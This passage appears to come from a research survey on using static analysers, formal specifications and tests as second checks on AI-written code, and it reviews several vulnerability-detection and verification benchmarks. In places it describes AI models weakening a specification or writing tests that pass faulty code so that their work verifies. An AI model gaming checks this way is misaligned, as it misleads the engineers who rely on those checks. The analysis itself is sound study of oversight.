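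The typical fault resembles the drug pump's overflow. A program needs memory for *n* four-byte numbers, so it multiplies *n* by four. If *n* is 1,073,741,825 and the result is stored in 32 bits, the product wraps round to 4. The program then reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers and writes all but the first over whatever comes next in memory.

Six conventional analysers together flagged 2 of the 90 pieces of code. Both reports concerned an unsafe function for joining text in the same code, not the overflow. When Blain and Noiseux gave the code back to the models that had written it, the models identified 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable (one review timed out).

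So the models missed 19, and the six analysers could have caught at most two of those. Adding the analysers would lower the miss rate from 21% to 19% at best. This is a poor result for static analysis, which MITRE rates as highly effective against integer overflow.

However, "formally proven" is too strong. The solver assumes *n* can take any 32-bit value. If another part of the program limits *n* to 1,000, the overflow can never happen, but the solver still reports it. The condition also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on most current computers C calculates memory sizes with 64 bits, so the product above would not wrap. Some of the analysers' 88 misses may therefore have been correct results.

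Blain and Noiseux tested only seven selected findings by running the code, and six worked. They also founded the company behind the tool. The models that reviewed the code, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were not the strongest available. Because the solver had flagged every piece of code in the review, a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

These objections cast doubt on how many of the 90 faults are real. They do less to weaken the point about pairing, that a second method catches the faults the first one misses only if it is sensitive to them.

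Other tools' results also depend on the kind of fault. In *CASTLE*, Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025) tested analysers, model checkers and language models on 250 small C programs that cover 25 kinds of weakness. ESBMC, a model checker, raised few false alarms but did poorly on faults such as *SQL injection*, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting the user add commands of their own. The rules of C don't forbid this, so someone has to state the property that a model checker should check. Language models did very well on short programs and worse on longer ones. Dubniczky and colleagues did not publish each tool's reports, which may contain vendors' proprietary information, so outsiders can't count the joint misses.

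A test's format can also put a tool at a disadvantage. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares two analysers with three language models on isolated fragments of code. One analyser identified none of the faults and the other fewer than 1%, while the best model identified 34%. But these analysers are designed to follow data through a whole project, which they can't do with a fragment, so the result is very weak evidence of what they would add in normal use.

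### When one of the tools defines the faults

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, June 2026) compared five settings of Claude with the static analyser Snyk Code on ten small JavaScript projects. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the analyser. Each Claude setting examined each project five times, and the best setting found 81% of the benchmark's 44 reference faults.

The reference faults were the ones that Snyk Code had reported, so Snyk Code scored 100% and the list could not include any fault that both methods missed. As the researchers say, the 81% measures agreement with Snyk Code. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for naming the right type of fault even if it pointed to the wrong file.

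Two of the disagreements between Claude and Snyk Code are more informative than the scores. In one project, a function that appears to send a command to a database only prints the text and returns an empty list. All 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection there, while Snyk Code correctly reported nothing. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a command that deletes an entry. Snyk Code again reported nothing, but Tal and colleagues think Claude was probably right.

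The reports alone were not enough to tell these two cases apart, because in both, all the Claude runs agreed and the analyser reported nothing. Neither a vote among the runs nor always trusting the analyser would have given the right answer both times, so a person had to check whether the text ever reached a database.

Repeating the review also added few new, reliable findings. Of 158 matches with the reference list, counted separately for each setting, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 reports outside the list appeared in only one. As the theory of repeated checks predicts, another run mostly found the same known faults again, though it produced different extra reports.

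Snyk Code was better at listing every instance of a repeated fault. In the largest project, several parts of the program delete or open files whose names an attacker might control. Claude reported some representative problems and then stopped. The best-scoring setting on that project found none of the reference faults of this type in any of the five runs.

### A count of joint misses

In October 2026 Snyk published a much better test, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used 108 faults in 20 open-source web applications. Some faults were already in programs written to demonstrate bad security, and the researchers planted others with an AI coding assistant. They did not take the list from any tool's reports, and they confirmed each fault with a working attack. For most faults, a report counted only if it gave both where the attacker's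 data enters and where it does harm, each to within two lines.

Snyk Code found 89 of the 108 faults and Claude Opus 5 found 85. Both found 73, only Snyk Code found 16, only Claude found 12, and neither found 7. Together they missed 6.5% of the faults, compared with 18% for Snyk Code alone and 21% for Claude alone.

If the fixed tool and the AI assessor had missed faults independently, about four faults should have escaped both. Seven did, which suggests that their misses were positively correlated, but a difference of three could easily be chance. Seven is also far below the 19 that complete overlap would have left. Five further AI configurations, including three of OpenAI's security scanner, found none of the seven.

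This is the most encouraging result for pairing so far, but part of it comes from Claude's instructions. Claude's built-in security review command tells the model to ignore one type of fault and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. The benchmark contains 20 faults of these types. Snyk Code found 18 and Claude found 9, so at least 9 of the 16 faults that only Snyk Code found were of types Claude had been told to ignore or play down. In a later run on 19 of the applications, Tal and colleagues replaced the command with a general request for an audit, and the same model found 16 of the 20. More than half of Snyk Code's contribution may therefore depend on instructions the user can change.

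The results also depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's scanner, running GPT-5.6 Sol, named the right file for 80 faults but came close enough to the right lines for only 34. A programmer who received those reports would probably have found many of the other 46.

Snyk employees built the benchmark, and the AI assistant that planted some of the faults used models from the same companies as the assessors. Nobody recorded which model planted which fault. Each configuration ran only once in the main comparison, so repeating it could change the totals.

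It is also unclear whether Snyk Code is a non-learned method. It gives the same output whenever the code and rules are the same, but a trained model can do that too. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, state that it uses machine learning to detect faults. If so, the two methods in this pair are more alike than the word "deterministic" suggests.

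### Smaller studies by university researchers

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on four real faults in plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. Other people had already reported the faults, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit each one. Each model examined each plugin with five prompts, three times per prompt. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found the known fault in 63% of its attempts.

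One fault went undetected in all 90 attempts. The plugin makes a visitor's text harmless by *escaping* it, which means replacing characters that a browser might treat as code. It then rearranges the escaped text, which can make it dangerous again. Models that reached this line classed the code as safe because the text had been escaped. The fault matters only if the site's owner turns on a certain option, which may also have led some models to skip it.

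Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, found none of the four faults. Even combined, the reports from Semgrep and all the models missed one of the four. Four faults are far too few to give a reliable rate. Neef and colleagues also used Semgrep's free version, and it might do better with more advanced rules. But the faults were real ones in popular software, and neither method was used to choose them.

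Tehrani, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Analysing Coding Bugs for LLMs and SAST*, gave GPT-4 and two analysers 32 short pieces of code with well-known security mistakes. GPT-4 found all but two of the mistakes, including every one that the analysers found. The analysers found nine mistakes according to the paper's individual results, but eleven according to its text. The examples came from GitHub and from Snyk's teaching pages, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

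Gnieciak and Szandala tested three analysers and three language models on ten small C# projects with 63 faults. The language model GPT-4.1 missed 8 faults and the analyser Snyk Code missed 21. They published counts for each project but not for each fault, so the number of faults that both methods missed can only be given as a range. In one project with three faults, Snyk Code missed all three and GPT-4.1 missed one, so both missed that one. In another with eight faults, each method missed one, possibly the same one. Over all ten projects, both methods missed between two and eight of the same faults, so Snyk Code caught at most six of GPT-4.1's eight misses and possibly none.

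Using both could also have left a programmer with up to 34 false reports to dismiss, 19 from GPT-4.1 and 15 from Snyk Code.

The next table puts the counts together. The last column shows how many faults would have escaped both methods if their misses were independent.

| Study | AI assessor | Fixed tool | Known faults | AI missed | Tool missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
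| Tal and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Snyk Code | 108 | 23 | 19 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Gnieciak and Szandala | GPT-4.1 | Snyk Code | 63 | 8 | 21 | 2 to 8 | 2.7 |
| Blain and Noiseux | The models that wrote the code | Six analysers | 89 | 19 | 87 or 88 | 17 to 19 | about 19 |
| Tehrani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two analysers | 32 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Neef and colleagues | Six models, all attempts pooled | Semgrep | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

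The last three pairs come close to independence only because the tools missed most or all of the faults. If a tool misses every fault, its misses are always independent of the AI's, but the tool is worthless. Low covariance is therefore not enough to recommend a tool; the tool must also catch a good share of the faults that the AI misses.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, come closest to measuring that share on a large sample. They used 1,080 pieces of code that GPT-4o had written, criticised and then revised, each for a task that invites a particular security fault. Human reviewers found that 39% of the revised pieces still contained that fault.

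CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, found 34% of the surviving faults and Semgrep found 54%, with 30% found by both. Together they found 58% and missed 42%. For every 1,000 pieces of code, about 390 were still faulty after the AI's criticism, and the two analysers would have missed about 160 of those. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 30% of the faults instead of 42%, so two fixed tools can share blind spots, just as two language models can.

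The analysers helped, but about half of Semgrep's reports were wrong. The 58% may not apply to a separate AI assessor, because GPT-4o was revising its own work and never had to approve or reject it. A newer model would also probably leave fewer faults, perhaps of different types. The sample is less varied than it looks, because it consists of ten attempts at each of 108 tasks.

### Letting the AI read the tool's output

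The joint miss rates above assume that the two methods work separately. But many systems give the analyser's output to a language model and let the model decide, so an error by the analyser can become an error by the model.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security fault and the other with the fault repaired. They built an analyser that writes notes about each risky operation, such as whether the program checks a length before copying data. They showed language models the same function with true notes, false notes or no notes. The false notes included false assurances, which described a missing check as present, and false alarms, which described an existing check as missing.

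True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False assurances lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, because the models looked for the check reported missing and found it. The models tended to examine the analyser's warnings but accept its reassurances, although false reassurances were the more dangerous error.

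Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. For one model, Liu and Gao recovered 12 points by having it verify each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed. The gain for a second model was half as large and may have been due to chance. Liu and Gao made up the false notes, so the experiment measures how models respond to wrong assurances, not how often real analysers give them.

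In the Snyk benchmark of 108 faults, one configuration of Claude also had to run Snyk Code and read its findings before reporting. It found 80 faults, while Snyk Code alone found 89. Claude was running at a lower effort setting, which may explain part of the shortfall. But when Tal and colleagues later ran it at the same setting without Snyk Code, it did about equally well, so the findings seem to have made little difference. A team that wants the 101 faults that the two methods found separately should keep both lists of reports and have a person look at the disagreements.

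### Faults that are not on the list

All these experiments count misses against incomplete lists of known faults. In the Snyk benchmark of 108 faults, the AI configurations reported at least seven real faults that were not on the list, and Snyk Code had missed all seven. Tal and colleagues found these by checking the AI reports. A fault that nobody planted and neither method reported would not appear in the table.

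The overlap between two methods' findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed, but the estimate is too low when the same faults are hard for both methods. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that the methods are independent, which is in doubt. If they are, the number of faults that both miss should be about the number that only the first finds, times the number that only the second finds, divided by the number that both find. For the 108 faults this gives 16 × 12 ÷ 73, or 2.6, but the true number was seven.

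The lists also consist mainly of security holes, which are faults in almost any program. Apart from Zietsman's functions, hardly any of the code contains a fault like the pump's misread daily limit, so the 6.5% joint miss rate does not apply to such faults.

Taking faults from later public reports, as Neef and colleagues did, at least means that the list doesn't depend on what either method finds. A company could do the same with its own code by recording which programs passed both checks and counting the faults that users and attackers report afterwards. For some products that would take years, and the count would still be a minimum, since some faults never become known.

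## Formal specifications and models written by AI

A fault like the pump's misread daily limit can be found only by comparing the program with a statement of what it should do. Proof assistants and model checkers make this comparison, so in principle they can catch faults that an analyser with general rules cannot. But an AI model may have written that statement too, and in model checking it may also have written the description of the system.

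### What a proof adds

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof covers every input. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. One of their examples is a search function in Java's standard library that added two positions to find the midpoint between them. The sum overflowed for very large lists, and the fault survived for nearly a decade because no test used a list that long.

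Until recently, few companies could afford proofs. Kleppmann cites seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. If language models write the proofs, people no longer have to do most of this work. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. Kleppmann expects programmers to eventually stop reading AI-written code too, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

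*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate what people still have to check. The proof is hundreds of pages long and most people could never check it, but the theorem fits in one sentence. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement, with its definitions and assumptions, means the same as that sentence.

This makes proof very attractive as a second check, even though the checkers themselves occasionally have faults.

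Often, though, there is no proof to check. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 342 short Lean functions to specifications from two benchmarks. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each function correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong. Of the 202 functions that passed the benchmarks' tests, it proved 30 correct and none wrong, which left 172 undecided. GPT-5.1 produced 36 proofs for 180 functions. Newer models are probably better at this, but they still fail often. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which uses specifications of real systems in a different formal language, GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving or refuting 44% of the targets with three tries at each.

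A missing proof is a nuisance rather than a danger, because the engineers know they don't have one. A valid proof of the wrong statement is much worse than having no proof, a view Miranda shares.

### A specification that accepts a wrong program

The difficulty therefore moves to the specification, as Kleppmann accepts. If AI writes that too, the result depends on *autoformalisation*, in which a language model translates ordinary language into a formal specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this going wrong on a very simple task.

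The task is to write a function, can_arrange, that takes a list of numbers and returns the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so for the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the only drop is from 6 to 0, the right answer is 1.

Dai and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3.6-Flash for a formal specification of this task 30 times. Five of the 30 were right. In words, they accept an answer r if:

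(r is the position of the last drop) or (r is −1 and the list has no drop)

Eight others all had the same wrong meaning:

(r is the position of the last drop) or (r is −1)

The second version leaves out the condition on −1, so it accepts −1 for every list. It is a weak specification. Now take a faulty program, which is equivalent to one that Dai and colleagues use:

```
def can_arrange(arr):
    i = len(arr) - 1
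    while i > 1:              # should be i > 0
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
        i = i - 1
    return -1
```

The program searches from the end of the list but stops one position too early. On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] it compares 3 with 2, then 2 with 1, then 1 with 0, and finds no drop. It never compares 0 with 6, so it returns −1. This answer violates the correct specification, because the list does have a drop, but it satisfies the weak one. The program always returns either the last drop or −1, so it meets the weak specification for every input, and a proof assistant would rightly accept a proof of this. A program that always returned −1 would also meet the weak specification.

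Taking a vote among the 30 specifications makes things worse, because the wrong meaning gets eight votes and the right one gets five. A larger vote would be even more likely to choose the wrong meaning, since the model produces it about 27% of the time and the right one about 17% of the time.

The mistake is also hard to find by testing the specification on correct programs, because the weak version accepts every right answer. Someone has to test it on wrong answers to see the problem.

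### How often AI-written specifications are weak

*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) tested AI-written specifications against wrong answers on a larger scale. Three language models wrote *contracts* for 164 Python exercises, ten per exercise. A contract consists of a precondition, which states which inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what the result must satisfy. The tool CrossHair then spent up to 60 seconds looking for an input on which the contract rejected a correct program, or an input that the contract allowed but the exercise excluded. It found no such input for 81% of the contracts written by GPT-5 Chat, the best of the three models.

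Most of the remaining contracts were still weak. Researchers measure this with *mutants*, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate fault. Richter and Wehrheim used faulty solutions written by an older version of ChatGPT as their mutants. Only 39.5% of GPT-5's contracts rejected every mutant, even when the researchers supplied inputs on which the mutants were known to fail. The figure was 29.9% when CrossHair had to find those inputs itself.

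Dai and colleagues cite the 39.5% as a share of the contracts that raised no false alarm. Richter and Wehrheim define the measure the same way, although in one sentence of their results they describe the figure as a share of all of GPT-5's contracts. If Dai and colleagues are right, about 32% of all the contracts passed both checks.

These percentages make the contracts look somewhat worse than they are. Half of the exercises had 55 or more mutants, and a contract failed if it accepted even one. The models are also from 2025. But an engineer who relies on a proof needs the specification to reject the particular fault in the program, and can't know beforehand what that fault will be.

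A specification can also be *over-strict*, meaning that it rejects some correct behaviour. One exercise asks for the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not itself prime. An AI-written postcondition required only that the result be a prime factor of the number, which is weak because for 15 it accepts 3 when the answer is 5. The same specification was also over-strict. It had no precondition, so CrossHair reported a fault in a correct program for the input 1, which the exercise excludes.

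Models that wrote only postconditions made this second mistake very often. About 87% of GPT-5's postconditions agreed with the correct program on the exercises' tests, but only 13% passed CrossHair's search. Asking for a precondition as well raised that 13% to 81%.

Over-strict specifications waste time, but people tend to notice them because correct programs fail the check. The exception is a precondition that excludes too many inputs. The contract then requires nothing of the program on those inputs, so a precondition that looks careful makes the contract weaker. The drug pump's harness had the same problem when its writer assumed that nobody would enter more than 30 ml.

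### Proving something easier

In those experiments, the model that wrote the specification did not write the programs under test. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had the same model write both in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks each program against the specification written alongside it. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each tried 11 programming-contest problems. The best, Gemma 4-31B, produced verified programs for 10 of the 11 when it could revise its work up to ten times using the verifier's error messages.

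Erfan and colleagues also ran programs on test cases from uDebug, a site where programmers share difficult inputs for contest problems. They found "several instances" in which a program that Dafny had verified against a weak specification failed the tests, but they give no count. They define success as verification by Dafny, but elsewhere write that verified programs also had to pass the tests, so it is unclear whether the 10 out of 11 includes any of these failures.

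An AI model can produce a program that passes verification by proving an easier statement than the one the user asked for. For example, one problem asks how many whole numbers x from 0 to L make ax² + bx + c divisible by d. A full specification requires the result to equal that count. Suppose a model instead writes that the result must lie between 0 and L + 1. The right answer meets this condition, but Dafny will also verify a program that always returns 0. In the extreme case, the postcondition is "true", which every program satisfies. An impossible precondition also lets any program pass, because the specification then applies to no inputs.

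When the verifier reports that a program doesn't meet its specification, the model can remove the error by either fixing the program or weakening the specification. Erfan and colleagues' repair instructions asked for a corrected file containing both the program and the specification. Repeated revision may therefore favour weak specifications even if the model isn't trying to cheat.

The obvious precaution is to fix the statement before the model starts, as Lean's comparator tool does by taking the theorem from a file that the user trusts. In Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment, the benchmarks supplied the specifications, and the models proved only a small fraction of their programs. These results can't be fairly compared with those for Dafny because the languages and problems are too different. Still, a high verification rate is much less impressive when the model also chose what to verify.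 Fixing the statement stops the model from swapping it for an easier one, but someone still has to make sure the statement is correct.

### AI-written models of existing systems

A model checker takes both a specification and a description of the system, and AI can get either wrong. If the description doesn't match the code, a property that the checker proves may not hold for the code.

A *spinlock* is code that lets only one thread, or strand of a running program, use some shared data at a time. A thread that wants the data keeps checking whether the lock is free and takes it as soon as it is. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows an AI-written model of a real spinlock in which checking and taking the lock are correctly represented as one indivisible step, as they are in the code.

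Suppose a program checks whether a lock is free in one step and takes it in another. Two threads could then both see that the lock is free and both take it. If an AI wrote a model of this program that combined the two steps into one, at most one thread could hold the lock in the model. The model checker would correctly report no violation in the model, but the real lock would occasionally fail.

Engineers look for such differences by *conformance checking* against execution traces. They add logging statements to the code, run it, and collect a *trace*, a record of the steps the system took. A model checker then checks whether the model allows those steps in that order. If it doesn't, *Specula* (2026) explains that the step where the trace and the model diverge shows engineers where to look. The method is older than AI-written models. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*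 (2026) mentions that the database company MongoDB checked its own models against traces.

Conformance checking covers only the runs that someone recorded. The faulty two-step lock fails only when two threads check it at nearly the same moment, so a whole day's traces might fit the wrong model. A model that allows far too much behavior will also fit every trace, though it is likely to violate the required properties and be noticed.

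Cheng and colleagues tested how well four language models from mid-2025 could write models of 11 real systems in TLA+, a widely used language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. For the spinlock, which has about 200 lines of code, between 80% and 100% of the logged actions fitted the AI-written models. They also tested about 2,200 lines of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. The best AI-written model for that code fitted only 15% of the logged actions, and most attempts failed before reaching this test.

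But the same Etcd model satisfied 92% of the properties the system is supposed to have. A team that ran the model checker but skipped the conformance check would have seen few violations, even though the model barely matched the code.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that the language models sometimes imitated well-known TLA+ models from their training data and left out what was specific to the system. This mistake is particularly misleading because the textbook version of an algorithm is usually correct, so a model checker will find little wrong with it even if the programmers' code has bugs.

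The conformance check itself also uses AI. An AI-written model often uses different names from the code, so Cheng and colleagues use another language model to match them. A language model also rewrites the required properties to fit each model. The researchers inspected the results and found no errors. They also changed the names and level of detail in two models known to be right, and all ten variants got perfect scores. This is good evidence that the matching doesn't reject good models, but much weaker evidence that it never hides a real difference between a model and the code.

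The Etcd figure is probably out of date because it came from an early version of Specula, a system that translates code into TLA+. A newer version, running on Claude Opus 4.8, has checked 48 open-source systems, including Etcd and MongoDB. This shows that AI can now produce models for many large systems, but not how closely each model matches its system. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, also from 2026, still cites the finding that AI-written specifications fail on conformance rather than syntax.

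Even poor models can help find faults. In Cheng and colleagues' study, AI-written models reproduced known bugs in five systems. When a model checker reports a violation, engineers can try to reproduce it in the real code, but they have no similar way to confirm a report that finds no violations.

A model can also match the code when the code doesn't do what was requested. An accurate model of the drug pump's software would include the wrong dose limit and fit every trace. Checking the model would reveal the fault only if someone supplied the right property. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, people define the properties for each system before the AI writes its model.

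Other papers, including *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) and *TLA+-Bench* (2026), study the translation of ordinary-language descriptions into TLA+. A model written this way doesn't copy the code's mistakes, but it can contain the AI's misreading of the description, as the specifications of can_arrange did.

### Ways to catch a wrong specification

**Human reading.** The simplest remedy is for a person to compare the specification with the request. In can_arrange, the mistake is one missing condition, which a careful reader might well spot. This is also the only remedy that can avoid the model's interpretation of the request altogether, provided that the reader uses the original request and not the model's summary of it.

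Miranda argues for human reading but gives no figures on how often readers notice a wrong statement, and concedes that shallow reading would remain a problem. Specifications of real software can also be much longer than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Erfan and colleagues spent about 300 hours writing 60 verified Dafny programs and another 50 hours resolving conflicts among themselves. Much of that time presumably went into the programs and proofs, but they also describe writing precise postconditions for paragraph-length requirements as demanding work.

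Running a specification on faulty programs, called mutants, exposes weaknesses that correct programs can't. The faulty can_arrange program is enough to reject the weak specification, as long as someone knows that the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] should be 1. The main limitation is that mutants are useful only if there is a trusted source of right answers, such as a correct program, and engineers who are building something new often don't have one.

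If an AI writes both the reference program and the specification, mutants won't reveal a misreading that appears in both. In the pump example, a reference program with that misreading would allow sixty doses of 1 mg in a day. Another program that allowed those doses would agree with the reference program, so nobody would count it as a mutant, and the wrong limit would pass.

In **round-trip translation**, a language model translates the formal specification into ordinary language and then back into a formal specification. A solver checks whether the two formal versions mean the same thing. If they don't, the specification is discarded.

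This check catches careless or unstable translations, but it is much less useful when a specification clearly states the wrong thing, because it doesn't compare the specification with the original request. The weak specification of can_arrange, "The answer is the last drop or −1", is easy to translate in both directions, so it could come back unchanged. A person could compare the ordinary-language version with the request, and may find it easier to read than the formal one.

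Dai and colleagues try to make it harder for a model to repeat its own mistakes. They collect ten specifications from the model and cut them into fragments, which a program uses to build two small formal languages for the task. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but each specification is structured differently in the two languages.

In one language, the statement "if the list is empty, the answer is −1" might consist of two ready-made blocks, "if the list is empty, then ..." and "the answer is −1". In another, it might consist of three, "if ... then ...", "the list is empty" and "the answer is −1". A model that writes in both languages has to build the statement differently in each and can't just replace one set of words with another.

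The model then writes ten specifications in each language. A solver, which is not a trained model, compares these model-written specifications and accepts one only if it can prove that a specification in the other language means the same thing.

Dai and colleagues tested this on the Python exercises from HumanEval+ and on harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They used three settings, one with GPT-5.4 mini and two with Qwen3.6-Flash. The faulty programs came from GPT-5.5 and, for the contest problems, also from wrong submissions by people. The table compares the method with round-trip translation and voting. The last two columns are averages over the three settings, and the final column includes only specifications that accepted every right answer.

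| Problems | Method | Tasks with an accepted specification | Accepted specifications that passed every check | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Round trip | 64.6% | 49% | 88.9% |
| HumanEval+ | Voting | 73.3% | 52% | 92.8% |
| HumanEval+ | Two languages | 29.8% | 60% | 98.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Round trip | 52.0% | 28% | 68.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Voting | 48.8% | 43% | 76.9% |
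| LiveCodeBench | Two languages | 8.8% | 57% | 96.2% |

Dai and colleagues compare their 98.6% and 96.2% with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative. The 78.3% is slightly higher than the table's figure for voting because round-trip translation beat voting in one of the three settings.

This is a large improvement, especially on the contest problems, where specifications from the best alternative let through 21.7% of the faulty programs and those from the two-language method let through 3.8%. But even a flawless proof checker would pass that 3.8%, because those programs meet their specifications. Dai and colleagues did not have an AI assessor review the same faulty programs, so it is unknown how many of the 3.8% an assessor would also have missed.

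The method achieves this partly by rejecting most tasks. It accepted a specification for fewer than one in ten contest problems, about 15 in each setting, so the 96.2% comes from a small sample. Around 40% of the accepted specifications still failed at least one check, though sometimes only because the solver ran out of time.

However, rejecting a task is often the right decision. The first ten specifications included a correct one for only 13% of the contest problems, and Dai and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how many tasks any method could get right. Voting accepted a specification for 49% of the problems. If that limit holds, voting accepted wrong specifications for at least 36% of them, and an engineer would have had no warning.

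The best evidence about shared mistakes comes from pairs of specifications that are both wrong. When the model wrote both in the same ordinary formal language, 25.2% of the wrong pairs on HumanEval+ had the same wrong meaning, compared with 21.9% when it used two dissimilar languages. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using different languages therefore makes a model's errors less correlated, but the effect is small on the easier HumanEval+ problems.

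Voting, round-trip translation and the two-language method all depend on one model's reading of the request. Dai and colleagues' method builds both languages from ten specifications written by one model, and the same model then writes in both languages. If all ten specifications treat "no more than 30 mg in 24 hours" as a limit on each dose, the model will probably make the same mistake in both languages, and the solver will correctly prove that the two versions agree. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the original ten had been right.

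Having a different model write in each language might help, but Dai and colleagues didn't try this. The experiments on N-version programming suggest that it would remove only some of the shared mistakes, because models from different companies often misunderstood the same problem in the same way.

Disagreement between the two languages can also reveal that the request itself is unclear. In one exercise, the task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the instructions don't cover the case where the second word is empty. When Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications in the ordinary way, 13 required the answer "true" in that case and two required "false", so a vote would have hidden the ambiguity. In one of the two special languages, eight out of ten specifications required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". Neither answer is a mistake,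 and no solver can choose between them, so the person who made the request has to say which one they meant.

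## Tests, harnesses and analyser rules written by AI

Most software never gets a formal specification, so the second check on an AI-written program is more often a set of tests or a static analyser. To write a test, someone chooses an input and states the output the program should give.

A language model can write such tests in seconds, but it can take the expected output from either the request or the program itself. If it uses the program, the test records what the code does. For example, a model that reads the drug pump's software might write a test that the pump would pass by allowing a patient sixty doses of 1 mg in a day.

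### Tests that record the fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three large Python libraries and planted small faults in the changed code, one at a time. They kept a fault only if the library's own tests missed it and Claude Haiku 4.5 could write a test that told the correct and faulty functions apart when shown both together.

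The researchers then gave the same model the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two, but not the correct version. The model had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
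|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Records the fault as correct | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Cannot tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong about both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

AI-written tests required the faulty behaviour 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed the fault. One fault in SciPy inverted the check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call ended in an error, and the AI-written test required that error. The model could write a revealing test for each of these faults when it had the correct function for comparison, but it rarely did so without that function.

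These tests also cause problems later, because they fail when a programmer fixes the fault, so the fix appears to have broken something. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and their tests forward through later changes to the libraries. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that recorded a fault still did so at the end.

Part of this result follows from the procedure, because the model had to keep revising each test until it passed, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The tests in the table that revealed faults were still failing when the model ran out of turns, and ordinary test-writing tools would have discarded them.

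In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) removed this pressure by letting models repair only compilation errors in their tests. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. Model-written tests detected about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty program, compared with 25% when written from the task description before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

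Writing the tests first is therefore an easy improvement, but those tests still missed three faults in four. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. In their terms, a test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one, and *detects* it if the test also fails because of that output. They collected 73,785 faulty AI-written programs, discarded 43,272 because almost any test exposes them, and took the hardest remaining fault for each task. AI-written test suites triggered between 32% and 39% of these 6,066 faults but detected only 1% to 2%, so for about a third of the faults, the wrong output appeared during testing and the test still passed.

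Hamidi and colleagues then had models write the expected outputs from the task description without seeing the code. Detection improved by around 6.6% on average, presumably percentage points, which still leaves most of the triggered faults undetected. The researchers deliberately chose hard AI mistakes, so the 1% to 2% rate does not apply to ordinary ones.

Researchers from one group at the University of Luxembourg took part in all three studies. Many of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that larger models might record faults more often, because they more faithfully follow the instruction to make the test pass. That is a guess, and larger models might equally detect that the code looks wrong.

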